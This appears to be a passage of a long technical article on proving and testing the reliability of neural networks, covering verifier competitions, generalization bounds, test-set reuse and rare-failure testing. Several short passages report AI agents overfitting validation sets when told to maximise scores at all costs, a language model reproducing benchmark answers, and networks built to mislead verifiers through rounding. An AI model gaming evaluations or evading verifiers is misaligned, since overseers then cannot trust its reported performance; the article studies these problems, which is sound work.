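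The bound of 1.5 is too loose to prove that y never exceeds 1.2, so a branch-and-bound verifier splits the problem into cases. If x ≤ 0, both units output zero and y = 0. If x ≥ 0, the first unit outputs exactly x and the second outputs at least x − 1, so y ≤ 1. Together, the two cases prove the property. Each split can double the number of cases, so a network with 50 undecided ReLUs could need more than 10^15 cases. In practice, good bounds settle most cases long before the verifier has split on every unit.

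### How hard the problem is in general

Some networks are hard for every known method, because a small network can encode 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list. A typical clause is "a or not b or c". In the network, each variable is an input from 0 (false) to 1 (true).

For the clause above, the unit ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c) outputs 0 if the clause holds and 1 if it fails. For each variable, the expression ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) is zero only when a is 0 or 1. The first output is 1 minus the sum of the clause units, and the second is the sum of the expressions for the variables. The 3-SAT problem has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0.

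The 2017 paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex proved, by reduction from 3-SAT, that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would therefore yield one for 3-SAT and every other problem whose solutions are quick to check.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time, used to support a stronger lower bound. It implied that some networks with n hidden units take time exponential in n to verify. An AI model at OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, and Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that results that assumed it no longer have that support. NP-completeness still holds because it never depended on the hypothesis, and whether any NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm remains open.

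The encoding is also useful for testing verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 networks built from random 3-SAT problems with known answers. Four tools solved all 100, while a deliberately simple one gave 14 wrong answers.

### What verifiers can handle

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 verification problems, known as instances. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines optimised linear bounds with branch-and-bound on a GPU, solved 94% of them. It has won every year since 2021. The results for five of the 13 tools were:

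| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

The wrong answers include claims of a violation without a valid counterexample. SuperSimple searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds, without branching. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs.

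Progress is clearest on the oldest benchmark, a set of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Kaulen and colleagues write that these properties cover input changes ranging from a single pixel to small changes in all 150,528 input values. But size alone is a poor predictor of difficulty. On two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 properties.

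Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but it gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. The transformer benchmark excludes most instances with counterexamples that an attack could find, so a false proof there would probably go unnoticed.

Some developers train networks to be easier to verify. Ladner and colleagues report results for two such classifiers of small colour images. The property is that changing each colour value by up to 2/255 never alters a correct label. The first network classified 83.5% of images correctly, and the verifier α,β-CROWN could prove the property for 66.0%. A wider version classified 85.4% correctly, but the verifier could prove the property for only 60.3%. Even with 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier ran out of time on 658 of 10,000 images for the first network and 1,433 for the wider one.

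Memory is also a limit. *Scaling Neural Network Verification* divides the work between two GPUs in two ways. The first splits both the weights and the tables of bounds, which cut peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes on a very wide network. But this method had to use intervals inside some parts of deeper networks, and on a six-layer network the bounds changed by up to 792. The second splits only the stored weights, which left the bounds unchanged and cut peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks.

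The bottleneck in branch-and-bound is the memory for the slopes α, and neither approach removes it. One small network had 1.5 megabytes of weights but needed about 1.5 gigabytes for its slopes, because the verifier keeps separate slopes for thousands of cases at once. Splitting the network's weights between two GPUs saved no memory.

Language models are even harder. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tried to certify the next word that GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, would predict when its internal representation of the input changed slightly. It succeeded for 40% of 50 samples at its main setting. The method estimates how far the output can move, then multiplies that by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54%, but some certificates were false, so the researchers raised the factor to 2. They found no false certificates after that, but the results are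 weaker than proofs because they chose the factor by experiment.

### Certificates that cover many models

Each competition result applies to one setting of the weights. A certificate for a region of weights would still hold after small changes to the model, such as quantisation, which rounds the weights to save memory. In the two-unit network, rounding each weight to the nearest multiple of 0.2 moves it by at most 0.1. The proof that y is positive at x = 2 therefore covers the rounded network and every other network in the region. NNV, one of the tools in the competition, now supports weight perturbations.

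Such a pass takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once, but the regions it can certify shrink quickly as layers get wider. If a unit adds 1,000 inputs that each equal 1, changing every weight by 0.01 can move the sum by 10. Every layer also introduces new uncertainty about its weights, whereas uncertainty about the input enters only at the first layer. A region small enough to certify will therefore often be too small to contain the model after further training. The earlier proofs about training plans hold for all weights because they concern algebraic identities, which do not depend on what the model has learned.

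Ranges can also make a single network easier to verify. Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, remove units whose outputs barely change over the input region being verified. Suppose three units always output between 0.98 and 1, and the next layer multiplies them by 2, −1 and 1. Their combined contribution lies between 1.94 and 2.02, so the verifier can delete all three and add this interval to the next layer's constant. The smaller network represents infinitely many networks, one for each value in the interval, and for each input in the region, the original gives the same output as one of them. A proof for the smaller network therefore holds for the original. The proof covers only those inputs, so a different property generally needs a new reduction.

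Developers often produce several versions of a model by rounding its weights or setting some of them to zero (pruning). The versions' weights may differ too much for one region to cover them all, but some of the work of proving a property for one version can be reused for others. *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) introduced FANC, which saves regions of intermediate values called templates. If the values at a template's layer fall inside it, the rest of the network always gives the right answer.

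For a new version, FANC adjusts the templates and checks that they still lead to the right answer. When it verifies an input region, it can stop as soon as the intermediate values fall inside a template. This was up to 4.1 times as fast as verifying each version from scratch. A 2023 successor, IVAN, reuses the list of cases from an earlier branch-and-bound proof, and was 2.4 times as fast on average for image classifiers. Both methods give a full proof, but only for the versions they check.

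*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes abstract gradient training, a method designed to cover every model that a training run could have produced if someone had altered the data within known limits. The method starts from known weights and keeps an interval for each one. At every training step, it bounds the gradient over all permitted data and all weights in the current intervals, then updates the intervals. A verifier can then check a property for all the final models at once. Multiplying two intervals takes up to four ordinary multiplications, so each step takes a few times as much computation as a normal training step.

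The intervals can grow much wider than the true range of the weights. Suppose a model has a single weight w, which starts at 0 and moves halfway towards the average label m at each step. The labels average 10, but an attacker may have changed each by up to 1, so m lies between 9 and 11. The update is w − (w − m)/2. After one step, w lies in [4.5, 5.5]. After two, the true range is [6.75, 8.25], but interval arithmetic gives [6.25, 8.75] because it treats the two occurrences of w as if they could have different values. After ten steps, the interval is 113 wide, while the true range is just under 2 wide.

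BiCert, by Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), deals with this by solving, at each step, an optimisation problem that accounts for the repeated weight. Its ranges can shrink as well as grow, but each step is much harder to compute.

### Proofs over real numbers and programs that round

Most of these proofs assume exact arithmetic, but deployed networks round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 1 + 2^24 rounds to 2^24, so s = (1 + 2^24) − 2^24 comes out as 0 instead of 1. A network could compute s and add 1000·ReLU(1 − s) to its output. The added term would be zero in a proof over real numbers, but on a machine that adds in this order, it would make every output too large by 1000. *No Soundness in the Real World* describes networks that exploit the order and precision of operations in this way, and they misled every verifier tested in the paper.

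An ordinary network is unlikely to contain such a term by accident, but smaller rounding errors matter when an output lies close to a limit. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the rules slightly. Ladner and colleagues point out that two tools could then both count as correct when one proved a property and the other "disproved" it. The 2026 competition required the input to satisfy its conditions exactly. A counterexample whose output missed the required value by up to 0.0001 still earned points, but the organisers did not use it to penalise a tool that had claimed a proof.

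They settle such cases by running the network with one fixed version of one program, and acknowledge that another implementation could lead to a different verdict. PyRAT accounts for rounding when it runs on a CPU. To certify a deployed model, a verifier would need to bound the error for every order of operations that the hardware might use.

### When the property is not what people want

Nobody can write a formula that is true of exactly the pictures that contain a stop sign. Verifiers therefore usually prove that small changes to a picture don't affect its label, which doesn't show that the label is right.

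Text is harder still, because words have no natural small changes. One competition benchmark uses networks that recognise, for example, when a user is asking a chatbot whether it is a robot. Its designers generated variations of each question, converted each one into a list of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box containing those lists. The property is that the network recognises every point in the box. The box may leave out paraphrases that nobody generated, and it may include points that correspond to no sentence. Of the benchmark's 1,080 instances, 662 have counterexamples, but each counterexample is a list of numbers that may not match any question a user could type.

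### The proposal to certify AI systems by proof

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework for proving that an AI system is safe. The framework requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier must then produce a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that world model, or a bound on the probability that it does not.

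One of the competition's benchmarks applies the same idea to a network that controls a drone moving in two dimensions. The property to prove is that the drone is stable within a certain range of states. The world model is a second network, trained to imitate the drone's physics. The combined network has only 275 parameters, and two tools solved all 80 instances, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. The proofs would apply to a real drone only if someone could also bound the differences between the second network and the drone, including the effects of wind and worn motors.

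*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Andrew Dickson, 2024) raises this problem for the whole proposal, arguing that nobody can model people, biology or other complex parts of the physical world accurately enough to support strong guarantees. Supporters reply that a world model need not predict exact outcomes. It can allow for any wind up to a certain speed, for example, and a monitor can switch to a simple backup controller if the wind exceeds it. This is a good answer for drones and power grids, but it is much less convincing for a system that gives advice, because a model that allowed for everything a person might do with the advice would rule out almost any useful answer.

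Another objection is that such proofs may not scale to larger models and more complex properties. DeepSeek-V3 has nearly 5,000 times as many parameters as VGG16, and the properties proved for VGG16 were much simpler than "causes no harm". *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, responds that developers do not have to deploy the network itself. They could use it to write an ordinary program and a proof that the program meets its specification, then deploy only the program. A small, trusted checker can verify the proof, so the network that wrote it need not be reliable. The speaker reported success rates of 27%, 44% and 82% for AI-written verified code in Lean, Rust and Dafny, three programming languages with tools for such proofs, and expected rapid improvement.

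By late 2026, AI systems could write far more difficult proofs. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with a proof checked in Lean. The Xena Project reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that about 45% of the 722 mathematics manuscripts OpenAI released that October included computer-checkable proof code. The shortage of people who can write formal proofs was long a standard argument against verifying software, but that argument is now much weaker.

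AI systems can also write the verifiers. Researchers at Stony Brook University used the coding agent Claude Code to build Vibecheck in two months, and it came second in VNN-COMP. It gave no wrong answers, but that alone does not prove it is sound. When Vibecheck reports that no counterexample exists, it does not provide a proof that another program can quickly check, as a Lean proof can be. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is to require such proofs from every tool, which would make it safe to use a verifier that nobody fully understands.

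Making proofs easier to produce helps most where people can already state precisely what they want, as with a compiler or an encryption protocol. The talk's example is the messaging app Signal, which the speaker's group is working to verify. A proof checker confirms that a program meets its specification, but people still have to decide whether the specification is right. Nobody has yet stated a requirement such as "never mislead the user" formally enough for a program to prove it.

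## How many models one random test sample can cover

People can often judge whether a particular answer is misleading even if they cannot write "never mislead the user" as a formula. Random testing needs only such judgements. A tester draws n inputs independently from some distribution, such as the questions that users ask, and marks the model's output for each one right or wrong. The measured error is the fraction of outputs marked wrong. The true error is the probability that the model's output for a new input from the same distribution is wrong.

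Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits how far apart the two can be. For one model, fixed before the tester draws the inputs,

probability that |measured error − true error| ≥ t is at most 2·e^(−2nt²).

For t = 0.01, the right side falls to 5% when n is ln(40)/(2·0.01²), or about 18,400. That many tests measure the error to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. The required number of tests does not depend on the number of parameters in the model or the number of possible inputs.

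The guarantee covers a model's average error over one distribution, not its error on every input. A model that is wrong only in a narrow region containing one input in 100,000 passes all 18,400 tests about 83% of the time. The tester then reports an error of zero, which is well within 0.01 of the true error. The guarantee also stops holding if users start asking different questions. Both limits remain when the rest of the theory extends the guarantee to more models.

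### From one model to a million

The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. This fact, called the union bound, lets many models share one sample. If a tester fixes M models in advance, the probability that any of their measured errors is off by t or more is at most 2M·e^(−2nt²). To keep this below δ, it is enough to have

n = ln(2M/δ)/(2t²).

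For a million models, with t = 0.01 and δ = 5%, n is about 87,500, less than five times its value for one model.

Because n grows only with the logarithm of M, one sample can cover a very large finite family. The earlier network with ten 32-bit parameters had 2^320 possible settings, but about 1.13 million inputs are enough to measure the error of every setting to within 0.01 of its true value. Each additional parameter bit requires about 3,500 more inputs. VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, would need about 15 trillion labelled pictures at 32 bits per parameter.

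If M is infinite, the formula gives no finite n, and for some families no finite n is enough. For example, if the family contains all functions from pictures to labels, then for any sample, some function in the family is right on all the sampled pictures and wrong on all the others.

### Infinite families that one sample covers

Other infinite families do allow a guarantee for all their members at once, called uniform convergence. The earlier threshold functions are an example. Each outputs 1 at or above some real number t and 0 below it. If the correct threshold is s, no finite set of tests can certify that t equals s exactly, but a random sample can estimate the error of every threshold.

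For t above s, the true error is the probability that an input falls between s and t, so it grows as t moves away from s. The same holds below s. If no single input value has positive probability, we can mark the thresholds on both sides of s with true errors of 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and so on, then add the functions that always output 0 or always output 1. This gives at most 201 functions. By the union bound, about 180,000 random inputs are enough to measure all their errors to within 0.5 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

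Every unmarked threshold lies between two neighbouring marked thresholds whose true errors differ by at most 0.5 points. Its measured error lies between their measured errors, and is therefore within one point of its true error. The tester doesn't need to know s or the distribution, because the marked thresholds appear only in the proof.

In 1971, Vapnik and Chervonenkis found a general condition. A family shatters a set of points if its members can label those points in every possible way. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the family shatters. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1 because they can give a single point either label, but they cannot label the left of two points 1 and the right one 0. Classifiers that divide a plane with a straight line have a VC dimension of 3 because they can shatter the corners of a triangle but no set of four points. For example, no line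 separates one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair.

If the VC dimension is d, the family can label n points in at most C(n,0) + C(n,1) + ... + C(n,d) ways, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k points from n. For straight lines and 1,000 points, that is about 167 million of the roughly 10^301 conceivable labellings. The proof of uniform convergence compares the sample with a second, imaginary sample of the same size. On the two samples together, the infinite family produces only finitely many labellings, so the union bound applies to those instead of to the models. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the family then satisfies

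|measured error − true error| ≤ c·√((d + ln(1/δ))/n),

where c is the same constant for all families and distributions.

If the VC dimension is infinite, no sample size works for all distributions. For any n, the family shatters some set of 100n points. If the distribution is uniform over these points, a sample of n inputs contains at most 1% of them, and some member of the family is right on the sampled points and wrong on the rest. Its measured error is 0 and its true error is at least 99%. Even a family with only one parameter can have infinite VC dimension. The functions that output 1 when sin(ax) is positive can fit any labels on any finite number of the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, because a suitably large a makes the wave change sign wherever necessary.

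### The dispute over large networks

The VC dimension of a ReLU network with a fixed architecture is finite but grows with the number of weights, so the resulting error bound is useless for networks with more weights than examples. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) describes a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which ordinary networks fitted training data with random labels. With two equally likely classes, such a network has zero error on its training data and a true error of 50%. A bound that covers every setting of the weights, whatever the labels, must allow for that gap.

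*Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) showed that the problem can remain even if we consider only the networks that training produces on the real task. In a simplified version of the paper's linear example, each input contains a signal that reveals its label and a long list of random noise. Training stores the noise of the training examples along with the signal. On a new input, the signal adds, say, 4 to the score of the right label. The new input's noise adds almost nothing, because it is nearly perpendicular to all the stored noise, so the classifier is almost always right.

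Suppose we reverse the noise in every training example. The signal still adds 4, but the reversed noise matches the stored noise with the opposite sign and adds −32, so the classifier gets all of these examples wrong. The reversed sample is just as likely to occur as the original. Uniform convergence therefore has to cover this classifier on this sample, where the measured error is 100% and the true error is below some small ε. Its bound on the gap between the two errors must then be larger than 1 − ε, even though every classifier in the family is good.

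One reply is that the classifier looks worse on the reversed sample than it really is, while a tester mainly worries about classifiers that look better than they are. Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem concerns two-sided bounds, which limit both kinds of error. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), adds that uniform convergence might still work for training with explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights. The theorem doesn't contradict Vapnik and Chervonenkis because, as *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* points out, uniform convergence can be necessary for learning under every distribution and still fail to explain one algorithm on one distribution.

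The dispute is about predicting a network's true error from its training data. A tester with 18,400 fresh examples can measure the error of any one finished network without having to resolve that dispute.

### Bounds from compression

The union bound normally divides the permitted error probability δ equally among the models. An unequal division also works, even for infinitely many models. Before seeing the data, give each model h a weight P(h), with weights that add up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model then satisfies

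true error ≤ measured error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

A common choice is a weight of 2^(−C) for a model that compresses to C bits, in a code where no description is the beginning of another. With a million training examples and δ = 5%, a model that compresses to 1,000 bits has a true error at most 1.9 points above its measured error. For a model that compresses to a million bits, the gap is at most 59 points. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend this idea to random choices among models. All these bounds hold when the error is measured on the training data, however the training procedure found the model.

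A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss on a token is ln(1/p) nats, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats. A bound on the loss is called vacuous if it is no better than guessing.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, covering models with up to nearly a billion parameters. It treated each document as one independent example. Language models can have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, so this required extreme compression, and the compressed models wrote poor text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) counted tokens instead of documents and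 gave non-vacuous bounds for LLaMA2-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model that people use.

Counting tokens limits the bound to contexts that appear in the training data. Tokens in a document depend on each other, so the proof holds every training context fixed and treats only the next token as random. For the context "The capital of France is", the bound concerns which words might have followed. It averages over all the training contexts.

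*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tightens this kind of bound and applies it to the Pythia models after training on about 20 tokens per parameter. In a typical case with weights rounded to 3 bits, the bound is about 1.8 nats above the measured loss. The length of the model's description contributes 1.2 nats of this gap. Smoothing, which gives every token a small minimum probability so that the loss cannot be infinite, adds another 0.5, and most of the rest comes from rounding the weights.

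The model's measured loss on its training text is about 2 nats, and the bound guarantees a loss of at most about 3.8 nats. This means the typical probability (geometric mean) the model gives the right token is about 13.5% on its training text, and the bound guarantees at least 2.2%, compared with 0.002% for guessing. The guarantee applies to the rounded and smoothed model, not the original.

Some non-vacuous bounds are only slightly better than guessing. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures complexity by the number of active features in a model's internal representation. With a calibration sample of 200,000, it guarantees that GPT-2 Small's loss is at most 14.84 bits per token. Guessing gives 15.62, and the measured loss is 7.37. With a sample of 32,000, the bound rises to 20.11 bits and is vacuous.

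A newer result bounds the average accuracy of a model's answers, which is closer to what users want. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied a model with 4 billion parameters after training on tasks with checkable answers. The base model was fixed before this training, so only the update to its weights counts towards the description. To shorten that description, they trained a teacher without tight limits, then trained a student to imitate it while adjusting very few numbers, and rounded each of those numbers to one of five levels.

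With 456,285 mathematics problems, an update of 1,000 bytes would add a penalty of about 9 percentage points, and a one-megabyte update would make the bound vacuous. Language models also sample words at random, so the proof treats the random numbers as part of the input, which makes each model a fixed function.

In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. Obtaining the guarantee meant giving up some accuracy, since the student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's. The guarantee holds only for new problems from the training distribution. Testing the student once on each of 4,096 new problems would give a tighter guarantee. By Hoeffding's inequality, its true accuracy would be at most 1.9 points below the measured accuracy, with the same 95% confidence.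 Compression bounds are more useful for explaining why training works, or when every labelled example has been used for training.

### Choosing models after seeing the results

Developers often test a model, change it in response to the score, and test it again on the same examples. The later models then depend on the test set, so the union bound for models fixed in advance no longer applies.

*(Not) Overfitting in Adaptive Data Analysis* illustrates this with random data. Suppose coin flips decide the right answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions, so every model has a true accuracy of 50%. A developer tests 1,000 models that answer at random and keeps the roughly 500 that score above half. The final model gives the majority answer of those 500. They each agree with the test answers about 51.3% of the time, and the vote combines these small advantages, so the final model scores about 71% on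 the test but still 50% on new questions. If the developer had fixed 1,001 models in advance, all their scores would have been within 7.3 points of their true accuracy, with 95% confidence.

In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) give the worst-case gap for yes-or-no problems after k scores as proportional to √(k/n). For models fixed in advance, the gap grows only like √(ln(k)/n). They also prove that the worst attack weakens as the number of classes grows, since learning that one guess out of 1,000 classes is wrong reveals little about the right answer.

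Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, describes a remedy that he developed with Cynthia Dwork and others. Developers can consult the test set, or holdout, only through an algorithm that compares each model's score on it with the model's training score. If the two are close, the algorithm returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. Otherwise it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* proves that one holdout can then validate a very large number of models, each chosen in response to earlier answers. The budget limits only how many models may overfit the training data.

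A competition leaderboard can reveal even less. The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt proposed in 2015, releases a new score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best. Its worst-case error shrinks as n^(−1/3), where n is the number of test examples. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved this to n^(−0.4) by adding randomness. With 10,000 test examples and ignoring constants, the errors are 4.6 and 2.5 percentage points, compared with 1 point for a single fixed model.

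### Budgeting a test set over many versions

Software teams use continuous integration, which automatically tests every new version of a program. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, built a version for machine learning that calculates how many labelled examples a team needs and warns it when to replace them. For an error of at most 0.01 with probability 99.99%, the numbers are:

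| Models tested | What the developer learns | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The result | 46,000 |
| 32 | Nothing | 63,000 |
| 32 | Whether each model passed | 157,000 |
| Up to 32 | Whether each model passed, with a new test set after the first pass | 63,000 |

In the third case, the developer sees only "pass" or "fail", so there are at most 2^32 possible histories of results. If the developer's method is fixed, each history leads to one next model, so the union bound can cover all of these models. The number of histories matters only through its logarithm. In the last case, every earlier result on the current test set must have been a fail, which leaves only one possible history at each step.

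Labels are often the main expense, and most are unnecessary when a new version changes few answers, because an input on which the old and new models agree cannot affect the difference in their accuracy. If the models differ on at most 10% of inputs, about 2,200 labels for each new version are enough to measure the difference in accuracy to within one percentage point.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same counting to AI agents that repeatedly modify themselves. In its system, REUSE, the agent proposes several candidates each round and learns only which one, if any, replaced the current version. With eight candidates per round and three replacements in the first 20 rounds, 583,680 histories are possible. REUSE reserves part of the error probability for each of them and for later rounds. At an overall error level of 5%, a candidate in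 round 21 must pass a test that a change with no real benefit would pass about once in a trillion times. If the candidate and the current version differ on 400 pass-or-fail tasks, the candidate must win about 270 of them, compared with 217 for a single ordinary test at 5%.

Sun and colleagues ran 200-round searches for better classifiers of forest data, with test sets of 2,000 or 10,000 examples. Under some other methods, up to 20.7% of the replacements were not real improvements. None of the replacements under REUSE had this problem, and its final performance was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative. The guarantee fails if the agent can see individual test results, because the count of histories would then be far too low.

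A benchmark with many criteria reveals more about its test set. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) considers leaderboards on which users can weight several criteria as they like, so many different models can be the best. With a fixed number of criteria, the required test set size grows like ln(k), where k is the number of submissions. If the number of criteria also grows like ln(k), the test set size must grow like √k.

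They also attacked four language-model benchmarks with a version of the majority vote, in which each submission sent questions at random to one of two models. When the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall score, the attacker's final entry came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 48.5% of trials. This rose to 95.2% when the leaderboard showed the separate task scores of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on all tasks.

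### What happened to real benchmarks

Deliberate attacks show what can go wrong but don't measure how often it does. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, built by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy was 3% to 15% lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11% to 14% lower on the new ImageNet one. Later models lost less accuracy than earlier ones, and the ranking hardly changed. If reuse of the old test sets had been the main cause, later models should have lost more, because their developers had seen more results. The likely cause is a small difference between the old and new pictures, which is a change of distribution that none of the bounds covers. Applying a guarantee to another distribution requires a further theorem, such as the one by Henry and colleagues that extends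 random tests to longer strings.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public leaderboards with final rankings on unused data in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models to measure the effect of choosing settings such as the learning rate by test score. The scores were usually only slightly too high, and the ranking of architectures stayed essentially the same. The 30 settings in each choice were drawn at random in advance, so the ordinary union bound applies. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about developers who base each attempt on the result of the last.

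In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested whether the good results occur because successful methods have short descriptions. They let an AI agent search for good models using a validation set, then summarised its method in at most 32 tokens. A second agent, which saw only the summary and the training data, largely matched the first agent's performance across eight datasets. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a validation set of 50,000 examples, the union bound over all such summaries limits the gap between the second agent's validation accuracy and its accuracy on new data to about 6 percentage points.

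Bertran and colleagues gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unused data. The short summaries could not reproduce those gains.

Even a single evaluation is unreliable if the model has trained on the test questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the language model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, along with their reference solutions, none of which were in its input. Its average score over 20 benchmarks was 85.2, the highest of four models, but counting every reproduced question as wrong lowers it to 68.6, the lowest of the four. This adjustment is severe, since the model might have solved some of those questions without having trained on them.

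Two other models scored 13.3 and 15.8 points lower on modified versions of familiar coding tasks. The modified tasks may be harder, but memorised solutions would produce the same drop. The reassuring studies of image benchmarks and Kaggle competitions examined developers who reused test scores, so they provide little evidence about models that were trained on the answers.

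## Rare and hidden failures that sampling misses

A model that has never seen the test questions can still pass all of them and then fail in use. Suppose it fails on a fraction p of inputs, and a tester draws n inputs independently from the same distribution as users' inputs. The model passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This probability falls to 5% when pn is ln(20), or about 3. After n passes, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n.

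For 300 passes, this gives the earlier figure of 1%. For 10,000 passes, the bound is 0.03%, which still allows up to 300,000 failures in a billion uses. 10,000 tests will miss a one-in-a-million failure 99% of the time, but it would happen about 1,000 times in a billion uses. A tester needs about 3 million tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day.

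### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades earlier. The best-known requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft is fewer than 10^−9 catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is a reasonable demand, since it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But by the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the requirement would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, of running without a failure.

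Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long a tester would wait to see one failure. If a system has a 10^−9 chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, it runs for an average of 10^10 hours, or 1.14 million years, before it fails. Testing 10,000 copies at once reduces the expected wait to 114 years.

Fixing each bug as it appears does not shorten the wait enough, because common bugs show up first and the remaining ones are increasingly rare. One program in their data failed on 98% of inputs after programmers had removed one bug, and on 0.08% after they had removed six. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused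 an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Another idea is to have separate teams write two programs, so that one can cover for the other. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a random 10% of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. Both fail on 10% of 10% of the hard inputs, which is one input in 10,000. If their failures were unrelated, both would fail on only one input in a million. Experiments with real programs also found much less benefit than independent failures would give.

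Butler and Finelli's calculation is less discouraging for systems that receive inputs rarely in use but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day in use but can process a test input every tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. Language models have a similar advantage, because a company that answers billions of queries a day could also run 3 billion tests. However, the answers to those tests have to be judged. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini returned to their earlier argument after computers had become much faster, and noted that doubts about the test equipment and the judging of outputs now mattered more. If an automatic judge never detects a certain kind of failure, 3 billion passes provide no evidence about it.

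### What prior evidence can add

A tester usually knows something about a system before running it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) represent this knowledge with two numbers, a and b. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that the system runs for at least another t hours is

((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))^a.

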